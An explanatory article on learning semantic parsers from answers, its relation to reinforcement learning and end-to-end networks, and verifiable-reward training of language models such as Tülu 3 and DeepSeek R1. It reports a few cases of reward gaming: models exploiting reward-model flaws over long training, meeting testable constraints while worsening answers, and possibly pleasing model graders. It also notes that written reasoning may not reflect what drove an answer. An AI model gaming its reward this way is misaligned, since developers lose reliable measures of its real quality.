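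The logarithm in the objective affects how much each question contributes to the update. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so a question that the parser has a 1% chance of getting right counts far more than it would if training maximized p directly. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same 1/p factor in recent methods for training language models. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning optimizes only a first-order approximation of the log objective. When a model has too many possible outputs to list, some can be sampled instead. *RL2ML* (2026) explains that the average over successful samples estimates the same gradient direction.

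### Searching and learning in turns

The formulas above assume a list of candidates, but the full list is far too long to write out. The average over all programs can still be computed, because the features belong to small pieces of a program. Dynamic programming computes totals for the pieces and combines them without listing every program. The average over working programs can't be split up this way, because whether a program returns New Mexico depends on the whole program.

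Liang and colleagues therefore use beam search, which keeps only a short list of promising candidates. It builds programs for short phrases and then joins them into programs for longer ones. For "borders Texas", it would combine the possible symbols for the two words in every permitted way, score the results, and keep the best 100. It would then combine those with the best candidates for neighboring phrases and again keep the best 100. The search ends with at most 100 complete programs for the question, few enough to run them all.

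The difficulty is that a good list requires good weights, and good weights require a good list to learn from. The solution is to alternate:

1. Set all the weights to zero.
2. Run beam search with the current weights to get up to 100 candidate programs for each question.
3. Run the candidates, and set aside any question for which none of them returns the right answer.
4. Adjust the weights to maximize the objective on the remaining questions.
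5. Go back to step 2. Liang and colleagues do this five times.

With all the weights at zero, the first search has almost no guidance, and only about 30% of the training questions, which tend to be the easy ones, have a working program among their candidates. Training on these questions improves the weights, which improves the search, and within a few rounds about 97% of questions have a working program. Nobody has to decide which questions are easy or when to introduce the harder ones. The procedure isn't guaranteed to converge, and the objective can have several peaks, so the optimizer may stop at one that isn't the highest. In the experiments, accuracy was fairly stable from round to round.

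AGGRESSIVE also starts with the easier questions, but it can learn from a question only if the parser's top choice is right. The beam method can learn even when the working program is ranked 40th, as long as the beam contains it, because the gradient moves toward that program. AGGRESSIVE therefore needs reasonably good weights before training begins, while the beam method can start from zero, although it still needs hand-made hints about which words go with which symbols.

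With 100 candidates per question, the learner may have to check up to 125,000 responses over five rounds of 250 questions, compared with 1,750 for DIRECT or AGGRESSIVE. The method is therefore practical only with stored answers.

This approach skips a question when every candidate fails. When at least one succeeds, the failures still affect the gradient through the average over all candidates, which lowers the weights of features typical of the failures. So Goldwasser and Roth aren't quite right to describe the approach as learning only from positive feedback.

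Liang and colleagues' experiment with different sets of features suggests that most of what the parser learns is about individual words. When they removed every feature that involves the words of the question, leaving only those that describe the program, accuracy on held-out questions was 23.1%. With only the word-based features and a count of the symbols used, it was 76.4%, and with all the features it was 84.7%.

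### Results on more questions, and on job postings

Liang and colleagues also tested their parser on the larger standard split of Geoquery, with 600 training and 280 test questions, and on Jobs, a set of 640 questions about job postings, 500 of which they used for training. They filled the Jobs database with random facts so that a wrong program would rarely return the right answer. They ran each test with a basic set of word hints and again with a slightly larger one.

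| Dataset | Basic hints | More hints | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoquery | 87.9% | 91.4% | 88.9%, trained on gold programs |
| Jobs | 90.7% | 95.0% | 88.0%, no training |

On Geoquery, a parser trained only on answers was about as accurate as the best parser trained on gold programs, and more accurate when given a few extra hints. The gold-trained parser didn't need a hand-made word list because it could learn the links between words and symbols from the gold programs. Each system therefore had human help that the other lacked. One version of the paper states that the new parser outperforms all existing systems, while the journal version describes the accuracies as "comparable", which is the better description.

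The Jobs result has less to do with the training signal. The best earlier system on Jobs used no learning. It matched words to database entries and used the entries' types to rule out impossible readings, which was enough to beat two systems trained on gold programs by more than 8 points. Liang and colleagues also used type constraints and credit them with much of the advantage.

### Did weak feedback beat gold programs?

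The different algorithms can be compared on the smaller version of Geoquery, with 250 training and 250 test questions. Goldwasser and Roth put their own results beside the earlier ones like this:

| Training method | Training signal | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DIRECT | 250 answers | 69.2% |
| AGGRESSIVE | 250 answers | 73.2% |
| Marginal likelihood, Liang and colleagues | 250 answers | 78.9% |
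| Combined perceptron | 250 answers | 79.6% |
| Combined perceptron, weighted blame | 250 answers | 81.6% |
| Parser of Clarke and colleagues | 250 gold programs | 80.4% |

The perceptron with weighted blame scored 81.6%, against 80.4% for the parser trained on gold programs. The gap is three questions out of 250, which could easily be chance. Even a much larger gap wouldn't show that right-or-wrong feedback works better than gold programs, because the two systems also used different learning algorithms. The gold-program result comes from the 2010 study, which used a support vector machine as its structured learner. The newer perceptron's parser also added words to its vocabulary whenever a program succeeded.

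Switching from DIRECT to the perceptron with weighted blame raised accuracy by 12.4 points with the same training signal. That is about ten times the gap between this perceptron and the parser trained on gold programs. A fair comparison of the two signals would train the same perceptron on gold programs. Every update could then move toward a correct program, without guessing which part of a wrong one caused the failure. Goldwasser and Roth don't report that experiment, but the extra information seems unlikely to make the parser worse.

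The closest thing to a fair comparison is in the 2010 study, where the same parser scored 7.2 points higher with gold programs than with AGGRESSIVE. That gap probably overstates the value of gold programs, since AGGRESSIVE ignores failures and later algorithms learned more from the same feedback.

The 78.9% for marginal likelihood also needs correcting, because it is an average over ten other ways of dividing the questions, not a result on the split that Clarke and colleagues used. When Liang and colleagues ran their parser on that split, it scored 84.0% with the basic hints and 87.6% with more of them. Both scores are above the perceptron's 81.6%, so the table's ranking is misleading. Goldwasser and Roth left out the version with more hints because it relied on a larger hand-made word list than theirs.

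The 84.0% is also higher than the 80.4% for gold programs, but the same objection applies. Liang and colleagues changed the learning algorithm and also designed a new formal language whose programs mirror the grammar of the sentence, which makes the right program easier to find. Their analysis of 34 errors from one development run suggests how much such design choices matter. Eleven errors involved a mislabeled part of speech or a sentence whose program the parser could not build, and two more involved words or phrases absent from training. Training on gold programs instead of answers for the same questions would probably have fixed few of those 13.

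## How it differs from reinforcement learning and end-to-end training

Response-driven learning, in which a learner tries something, gets +1 or −1 and adjusts itself, resembles reinforcement learning. Roth calls the two "conceptually related, but technically different". He also separates response-driven learning from training a neural network to go directly from question to answer. His brief argument is that response-driven learning aims to learn a complex structured model, such as a semantic parser, whose output a computer can execute. This distinguishes it fairly well from the direct network but much less well from reinforcement learning, which can also train that kind of model.

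### The parser as a reinforcement learner

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that measures success. The action may change the state, and then the agent acts again. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. Training looks for a policy that collects a lot of reward over the whole sequence. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, writes the total reward after time t as

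G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

where γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

Geoquery needs very little of this. The parser receives a question, outputs one program and gets one reward, so the sum has a single term. The program doesn't change the database or affect which question comes next. Researchers call this one-step case a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The player chooses which arm to pull, and the context is any information that helps with the choice. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes bandit problems as reinforcement learning in which actions do not affect the environment. For a parser, the question x is the context, each possible program z is an arm, and the policy is p(z | x), the probability the parser gives to each program.

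A parser that builds its program one symbol at a time can be treated as taking a single action, because each step only adds a symbol to the unfinished program and the reward arrives at the end. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) make this argument about language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They conclude that the usual way of training these models on right answers is a contextual bandit in which the whole text is a single arm.

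Some of the earlier tasks have several steps. In the task based on Windows help articles, each click changed the screen and therefore the options for the next click. Branavan and colleagues called their method reinforcement learning, but Clarke and colleagues distinguished their own work from Branavan's by the kind of text involved, not by the learning method.

### Looking for a technical difference

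The best candidate for a difference from reinforcement learning is that the parser can try the same question again. In an ordinary bandit problem, a news site shows a visitor one headline and records whether the visitor clicks, but there is no record of what another headline would have done. A parser with stored answers can run a hundred programs for the same question and check each result against the answer. Goldwasser and Roth contrast this with active learning, in which the learner keeps asking a human teacher for more information.

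This is a large practical advantage, but it comes from having an executor and stored answers, regardless of the learning algorithm. If live users judge the answers, as they did for the academic search tool of Iyer and colleagues, the parser is in much the same position as the news site. Reinforcement learning can also use the advantage when it exists. *Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing* (Liang, Norouzi and colleagues, 2018) treats semantic parsing as reinforcement learning with a reward at the end. Running the same program twice always gives the same reward, so the method, MAPO, records what it has explored and directs its search toward new programs.

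Another candidate is the reuse of successes. AGGRESSIVE and the combined perceptron store successful programs and train on them again later. The simplest policy gradient method, REINFORCE, does not. It samples a program z from the policy, runs it, and makes this update:

w ← w + η · R(z) · ∇ log p(z | x)

Here η is the step size, R(z) is the reward, and ∇ log p(z | x) is the direction that makes z more likely. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the policy changes only after a success, which becomes more likely. The method then discards the sample. If the policy gives a working program a probability of 0.001, the learner will find it about once in a thousand attempts, and other updates may lower its probability in between.

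MAPO solves this with a memory of its own. It splits the expected reward into a part for remembered programs and a part for all the others:

expected reward = π_B · E[R, in memory] + (1 − π_B) · E[R, outside memory]

π_B is the total probability that the policy gives to the remembered programs. The sum is still the ordinary reinforcement learning objective, but the learner no longer needs luck to include its past successes. (Early in training, MAPO also sets a minimum for π_B, which distorts the objective but helps the learner get started.) On WikiSQL, a set of questions about tables, it reached 74.9% accuracy without gold programs, ahead of several fully supervised systems.

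Both approaches can store successful programs, but AGGRESSIVE trains on them as if they were gold annotations, while MAPO weights each one by its current probability. Treating every success as gold is risky because some programs produce the right answer by luck, such as one that computes 2+2 for "what is two times two".

Roth's own criterion, that the model is complex and structured, is the weakest of the three because a reinforcement learning policy can be any model that chooses outputs, including a parser with type constraints. Roth also writes that the supervision protocol is "independent of the learning model itself" and could train ordinary sequence-to-sequence networks, which would mean that the model's structure doesn't define the method.

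Some differences in practice remain. Clarke and colleagues' parser always runs its highest-scoring program, whereas reinforcement learners usually try other options deliberately. The MAPO paper adds that most reinforcement learning research measures reward in the training environment, while a parser has to answer questions it has not seen. But even the 2010 algorithms closely resemble some reinforcement learning methods. DIRECT learns to predict which programs will earn +1 and picks the one with the best score, much like methods that learn the value of each action. AGGRESSIVE repeatedly trains on its own successful outputs. Samineni and colleagues argue that a widely used reinforcement learning method for language models does nearly the same thing, but also includes failures as negative examples. In their experiments on math problems, supervised training on the model's own checked outputs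 did about as well as that method.

### One quantity, added or multiplied

The marginal likelihood method of Liang and colleagues looks further from reinforcement learning, because it comes from statistics and has a hidden variable where the agent's action would be. Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017), in *From Language to Programs*, showed that for any single question the two approaches maximize the same quantity. Let the reward be 1 if a program returns the right answer r, and 0 otherwise. The expected reward for a question x is then

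Σ R(z) · p(z | x) = Σ p(z | x), over all z with execute(z) = r

The right-hand side is the marginal likelihood, p(r | x). The programs with a reward of 0 are exactly those that the marginal likelihood leaves out. In the earlier Texas example, two candidates returned New Mexico, with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05, so both sides are 0.25.

The approaches differ only in how they combine questions. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of a right answer to each question, then reinforcement learning maximizes

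p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

and marginal likelihood maximizes

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

For a parser that samples one program per question, the sum is the expected number of right answers, and the product is the chance of getting every question right. The two can favor different parsers:

| | Easy question | Hard question | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.009 |
| Parser B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.200 |

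The sum slightly favors A. The product favors B by a factor of 22, because A almost never gets the hard question right.

In practice, the learner maximizes the logarithm of the product, which is the sum of the logarithms. The slope of log p is 1/p, so a small gain in probability has a weight of about 1.1 on a question that the parser gets right 90% of the time and 100 on one that it gets right 1% of the time. Under the plain sum of probabilities, both gains have a weight of 1.

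The expected-reward update for a question shrinks in proportion to its chance of success. The likelihood method's weight of 1/p mostly cancels this imbalance, so the method doesn't learn 100 times more from the hard question than from an easy one. In the Texas example, the gradient for `next_to` was +0.45 under marginal likelihood. Under expected reward it is 0.25 × 0.45, or about +0.11. On a question with a 1% chance of success, the expected-reward update is only a hundredth of the likelihood update. Reinforcement learning can therefore almost ignore the questions it usually gets wrong, and Guu and colleagues' experiments favored the likelihood weighting.

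The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so Liang and colleagues set aside questions with no working program. Such a question adds nothing to the plain sum.

To search for programs, reinforcement learning usually samples from the policy, while marginal likelihood usually relies on beam search. If one program has a probability of 0.99, then 32 samples have a 72% chance of all being that program, whereas a beam of 32 can also hold 31 others. But Guu and colleagues point out that the search and the weighting are separate choices, so a system can combine beam search with either objective.

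### How much the logarithm matters

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, find the same pattern in the training of language models. They show that several popular algorithms maximize the average of h(p), where p is the probability of a correct answer and h is an increasing function. For REINFORCE, h(p) is p. For methods that keep only the correct samples and average over them, h(p) is close to log p. A common group-based method falls between the two, and its h(p) is close to the arcsine of √p.

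They see no reason to prefer any of these to plain p. For a single question, every increasing function of p is maximized at the same point. With many questions, a flexible enough model has the same best solution under all of them, which is to put all its probability on correct answers. They also object that maximizing log p is maximum likelihood only if there is one correct answer. That objection is weak for Geoquery, where the stored answer is one observed fact and the programs are unobserved ways to compute it, but stronger for Crossblock, where any sequence of moves that clears the grid counts as a success.

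*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* gives reasons to think the choice does matter during training. It starts from the expansion

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Here (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts in a row all fail. Keeping only the first term leaves p − 1, which is ordinary expected reward apart from a constant. Each further term puts more weight on hard questions. If the learner keeps T terms, a small gain in p has a weight of (1 − (1 − p)ᵀ)/p, which works out as follows:

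| Terms kept | Weight at p = 0.9 | Weight at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected reward) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 14.9 |
| 128 | 1.1 | 72.4 |
| All (logarithm) | 1.1 | 100 |

A learner can get T terms by sampling T outputs per question and dividing the update by the number of successes, whereas REINFORCE divides by the number of attempts. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, the new method gives that success a weight of 1 instead of REINFORCE's 1/16.

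In an image classification experiment, where the exact likelihood is easy to compute, expected-reward training did not meaningfully improve on its low starting accuracy, even with many samples per image. The new method came close to exact maximum likelihood with enough samples. In a maze task, it did better with 4 attempts per maze than a standard reinforcement learning method did with 128. But on a small fixed set of math problems, the standard methods improved faster at first, and the new method overtook them only after about 30 passes through the data.

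These results are compatible with Davis and Recht's argument. Training on two objectives can follow very different paths even when both have the same best solution, and real training stops well before a perfect solution. The logarithm seems most useful when success is rare, as it usually is when a parser starts with little guidance.

Roth's phrase "technically different" fairly describes the algorithms his group used in 2010, but it doesn't mark a boundary between two kinds of learning. When the parser proposes one program per question, response-driven learning is a contextual bandit with an unusually convenient environment. Guu and colleagues suggest that the reinforcement learning term "sparse rewards" may describe the difficulty better. *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations* (Misra, Chang and colleagues, 2018) gives a single update equation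 that covers three families of algorithms for learning from answers. Someone building a parser can therefore use techniques from either field.

### Networks that produce the answer themselves

Roth's other comparison is with a network that reads a question and a table and produces the answer without an intermediate query. The network can learn from the same question-answer pairs as the parser. The answer "New Mexico" is weak supervision for the parser, because the parser outputs a program and the answer only helps to judge it. The same answer is full supervision for the network, because it is the complete correct output.

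An end-to-end network also avoids a problem with execution. A small change in a parser's weights usually leaves its top program and the database's answer the same, but sometimes the answer changes abruptly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. REINFORCE gets around this by using only the gradient of the program's probability and treating the executor as a black box. An end-to-end network makes the whole calculation differentiable, so training can work backward from an error in the answer to every weight.

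*Neural Enquirer* (2015) did this by replacing the database engine with a series of smooth operations on numerical representations of the question and table. *Neural Programmer* (2015) kept recognizable arithmetic and logic operations but blended their results by weight instead of choosing one. For the question "How many states border Texas?", suppose the network gives a weight of 0.9 to counting the bordering states, which yields 4, and 0.1 to counting all states, which yields 50. The blended output is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 50 = 8.6. Moving the weights to 0.91 and 0.09 lowers the output to 8.14, which is closer to the correct answer of 4, so training can determine which way to adjust the weights. But no single operation returns 8.6, and a user wants the result of one operation. In *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer* (2016), the network makes a definite choice at each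 step after training, which is close to writing a program.

*TAPAS* (2020) answers questions about tables without generating a logical form, after pre-training. It avoids logical forms for practical reasons. The formal language has to be expressive enough for the questions people ask, and the model has to follow the language's rules while producing a query that is only a step toward the answer. *TAPAS* matched or beat other systems, including semantic parsers, on three datasets, so good accuracy on benchmarks of this kind does not require a logical form.

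A program is easier to inspect than a network. A person who gets the answer "Alaska" can read `largest(state(all))` and see that Texas is missing from the query. Jin and Zhu's audit of BIRD relied on reading queries this way, which isn't possible with a network's weights. A database also adds up a million rows exactly, while a network without an exact operation for addition has to learn an approximation.

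A program's answers also update when the data changes. If someone corrects the area of New Mexico in the database, the Texas query uses the new figure immediately, without retraining. A network that has memorized answers can't do this, but one that reads the table each time can if the table fits into its input. Even then, it isn't guaranteed to use the new figure correctly.

The main difficulty with using programs is searching for the right one. Guu and colleagues' experiments include a small world consisting of a row of people in colored shirts and hats, which allows more than 10¹⁵ well-formed programs. Only a few of them express what a given set of instructions means, and the learner has no gradient through the executor to guide it toward them. An end-to-end network avoids that search but lacks the exact execution and the readable query. Roth's distinction is much clearer for end-to-end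 training than for reinforcement learning, because removing the program changes what the system can do after training.

### Written reasoning as a hidden program

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Training on right answers treats this reasoning much like a parser's program. The training data contains the question and the answer, the model fills in what comes between, and only the answer gets checked. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* uses one formula for both cases:

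p(answer | question) = Σ p(z | question), over all z with f(z) = answer

f can run z when z is code, and it copies out the final answer when z is written reasoning. Both cases have the same objective, so the comparison between sums and logarithms applies to both.

But the two versions of f differ in how much they compute. Changing `const(texas)` to `const(ohio)` in the query makes the database return a different state. If someone changes "Texas" to "Ohio" in a finished piece of reasoning but leaves the last line alone, f still returns New Mexico, because it only reads the last line. The reasoning may well have influenced the answer, since the model generates each token based on the earlier ones. In that case the model itself carries out the steps, and it can miscalculate or write a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. The written reasoning therefore may not show what determined the answer.

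The reward doesn't correct this, because it doesn't distinguish useful steps from useless ones. Samineni and colleagues note that a common training method gives every token in a correct response the same credit, including those in false or useless steps. It also divides the credit or blame by the length of the response, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets half the penalty of a token in a wrong answer of 500. They argue that this division is the main reason reasoning grows longer during training, which others have taken as a sign of deeper thinking. If they are right, many of the extra steps have no function, whereas an extra symbol in a program usually changes the result.

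So "hidden program" describes well how training treats written reasoning, but describes poorly how the reasoning produces an answer. It fits better when software does some of the work. If a model writes code, runs it and uses the result, that part of its reasoning is a program in the full sense. Software has an even larger role in a proof written for Lean, a proof checker, because it verifies every step and a correct conclusion isn't enough to pass.

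## Training language models on outcomes that can be checked

Developers train language models on answers that can be checked, using a method similar to that of Clarke and colleagues. The model writes several answers to the same question, software checks each one, and developers update the model to make the answers that passed more likely. For a math problem, the software compares the final answer with a stored one. For code, it runs unit tests, which compare the code's output with the expected output for particular inputs.

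Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, called this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", and the name has stuck. A verifiable reward is one that an automatic check computes. For a question x and an answer y, theirs is

v(x, y) = 10 if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.

This is the same as the 2010 feedback function except for the numbers. Lambert and colleagues present the method as new but also describe it as a simplified form of earlier work, some of which trained models on the results of running the code the models generated.

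Tülu 3 is a family of openly documented models, and verifiable rewards were the last step in its training. The models had already learned from example answers and then from preferences, which are pairs of answers with a label for the better one. The last step used about 30,000 prompts. Half were math problems with stored answers. The other half were instructions with a constraint that software can test, such as a word limit. The largest model scored as follows after each step:

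| Benchmark | Example answers | Preferences | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K, grade-school problems | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| IFEval, checkable instructions | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| HumanEval, short programs | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Average of all benchmarks | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

The gains are mostly small, and nearly half of the improvement on MATH only recovers what the model had lost in the preference step. Lambert and colleagues picked the best version of each model by its scores on a set of tests that includes these benchmarks, which slightly inflates the results. They found that the automatic check worked better alone than with added scores from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers a judge would prefer.

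### R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried the same kind of reward without the earlier steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company made R1-Zero by taking a model that had only been pretrained to predict text and training it directly on whether its answers were right. The model saw no worked solutions during this stage. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct it to write its reasoning and then an answer, each between its own pair of markers.

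R1-Zero's reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. The accuracy reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the format reward encouraged the model to keep its reasoning inside the markers. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because software could not easily check them. It also avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that, over long training, a model learns to exploit their flaws.

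On the 2024 AIME, a US high-school math competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The competition took place before DeepSeek finished collecting its pretraining text, so that text may include some of the problems. DeepSeek removed matching passages but concedes that paraphrases could have remained. Leaked problems are unlikely to explain most of the gain, though, because R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a Chinese olympiad that took place after DeepSeek had collected the text.

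The reasoning also became longer, and words such as "wait", "verify" and "wrong" became five to seven times as common, although nobody had rewarded the model for rechecking its work. The word counts are weak evidence that the rechecking helped, especially since Samineni and colleagues argue that a quirk of the update can lengthen reasoning by itself.

### The group-relative update

R1-Zero learned through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced. Tülu 3 used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. That network is usually about as large as the language model, and the prediction is hard because the model may later contradict what it has written. GRPO drops the second network and instead compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers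 to the same question.

For a question x, the model writes a group of G answers, z₁ to z_G, which earn rewards R₁ to R_G. Each answer then gets a score called its advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

Suppose the model writes 8 answers and 2 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages always add up to zero, so the rarer outcome gets the larger number:

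| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all 8 answers pass or all 8 fail, every reward equals the mean and the check teaches the model nothing. The formula would even divide zero by zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes. This happens often at the extremes. A model that gets a question right 1% of the time has an 85% chance of failing 16 times in a row. Since an answer's advantage depends entirely on its group, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, developers usually run GRPO with many more answers per question than other methods need. (R1-Zero could still learn something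 from a group of wrong answers if some earned the format reward and others didn't.)

Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation also makes the size of the reward irrelevant, so rewards of +1 and −1, as in 2010, would produce the same advantages as 1 and 0. But the division changes how much each question counts. A small gain in the chance p of a right answer gets a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is about 10 for a question that the model gets right 1% of the time. For the same question, the weight would be 1 when maximizing expected reward and 100 when maximizing the logarithm of p.

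The learner then adjusts its weights to increase the average of this quantity over the group:

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − β · KL

Here ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the new weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Raising ρᵢ for a correct answer increases the total, and so does lowering it for a wrong one. The clip function limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. With ε = 0.2, which Tülu 3 used in PPO, a correct answer stops having an effect once it is 20% more likely than when the model wrote it. Many programs compute the ratio for each token instead of the whole answer.

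The last term, KL, measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for moving. Tülu 3's reference was the model before this stage of training, and a weaker penalty usually lowered the average score across benchmarks. DeepSeek wanted R1-Zero to move much further, so it replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

### What the final R1 took from people

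R1-Zero was good at math but awkward to use. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it had little training in tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, from the same pretrained model in four steps:

1. Train it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. Apply reinforcement learning with automatic checks, plus a reward for staying in one language.
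3. Train it on about 800,000 further examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning problems, for which DeepSeek sampled several answers and kept only correct ones. The rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
4. Apply reinforcement learning again, with automatic checks for reasoning and reward models for everything else.

In step 1, people mostly edited the examples rather than writing them. DeepSeek sampled solutions from R1-Zero and discarded those with wrong answers. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more by following their examples, and people checked the results. In step 3, DeepSeek reused example answers from an earlier model for many of the general tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* states that human annotation supplied the training data where no reliable automatic signal existed.

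| Model | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after step 1 | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 after step 2 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 after step 3 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 after step 4 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The edited examples made the model far better at following instructions. They may also have made it worse at math, since R1 never matched R1-Zero's score on the Chinese olympiad. This fits DeepSeek's earlier suspicion that human patterns of reasoning could limit a model, although the two models' training also differed in other ways.

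Step 1 used a few thousand examples to raise the pretrained model's score on the same competition from 15.6% to 59.0%, which was most of the improvement that R1-Zero had needed 10,400 steps to reach. Ordinary supervised training works very well once checked solutions are available, but these solutions came from R1-Zero, which had found them by trial and error.

### What has changed since 2010

| | Parser of Clarke and colleagues | R1-Zero |
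|---|---|---|
| Knowledge before training | Short word lists and WordNet | Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Accuracy before training | 22.2% of its training questions | 15.6% on AIME 2024 |
| Output | A database query | Reasoning in free text, then an answer or code |
| Check | The database's answer against a stored one | The final answer against a stored one, or unit tests |
| Outputs checked | Up to 1,750 | About 5.3 million |

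The check has changed least. It still covers only the outcome, and people still have to supply the right answers. Math competitions come with answer keys, but some of the coding problems that DeepSeek collected for R1 had no public tests. For those, DeepSeek used a language model to write programs that generate test inputs. It then ran the tests on solutions that people had submitted to contest websites, and kept the tests that correct solutions passed and that exposed faults in incorrect ones. The check was automatic during R1's training, but it depended on a large amount of existing human work.

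The biggest difference between the 2010 parser and R1-Zero is pretraining. The parser needed hand-made hints to connect "borders" with `next_to`, whereas R1-Zero's starting model had already been trained on huge amounts of mathematics and code. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages in the pretraining data contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. So R1-Zero learned without worked solutions only in its final stage of training. Researchers disagree about whether that stage adds new ability or mainly makes existing ability more reliable.

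R1-Zero could write anything in its reasoning, so it lacked most of the constraints that guided the parser. It needed a strict format mainly so that software could find its answer.

The large number of checked answers makes up for much of this looseness. R1-Zero's training checked 512 answers per step, 16 for each of 32 questions, for a total of 5.3 million over 10,400 steps, as shown in the table. The run took about 198 hours on 512 graphics processors and averaged more than seven answers per second. DeepSeek puts the rental cost at $202,000, not counting pretraining.

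### Descriptions from OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI traces its reasoning models to RLSlow, a project that began before DeepSeek published anything on R1. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that RLSlow produced its first convincing results in mid-2023, "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". *DeepSeek-R1* describes its result in similar terms and attributes it to hard questions, a reliable check and enough computing power.

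OpenAI announced *GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026 and credited the model to work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. Software can check success on both. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of longer computer tasks. These results fit the idea that models improve fastest where a check exists, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and how much from better pretraining.

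### Tasks without an automatic check

A program can't judge whether a poem or a piece of advice is good by comparing it with a stored answer. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, a researcher named Jordan says that readers' preferences are too subjective to suit reward-based training as well as math and code do. Developers have still found several substitutes for stored answers.

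The most cautious approach is to check only the part of a request that software can test, as Tülu 3 did with its constraints. A word limit is easy to verify, but an answer can meet the limit and still be useless. Lambert and colleagues saw models satisfy such constraints in ways that made the rest of the answer worse.

Another substitute is a language model that judges attempts against a reference answer. For some of the reasoning problems in step 3 of R1's training, DeepSeek gave a model the question, the reference answer and R1's attempt, and had it label the attempt correct or incorrect. This helps when the same answer can take many forms that simple matching would miss, but someone still has to know the answer.

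For requests with no right answer, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. A language model judged which response in each pair was better, following instructions much like a grading rubric. It had to write its own answer first, look for mistakes in both responses, consider whether each was helpful, relevant and concise, and then choose one of five verdicts from "significantly better" to "significantly worse". DeepSeek ran each comparison four times, varied the order of the responses, and dropped pairs with close scores. It also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model wouldn't favor responses just for being long.

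The final step of R1's training, which used this reward model, raised its AlpacaEval score from 62.1 to 87.6. A language model also grades AlpacaEval, so part of the gain may come from R1 learning to write answers that such graders score highly. Two results that don't rely on a model's grading are stronger evidence for model judges. R1's score for following instructions, which software checks, rose by 5 points in the same step. R1 also shared first place in a style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers.

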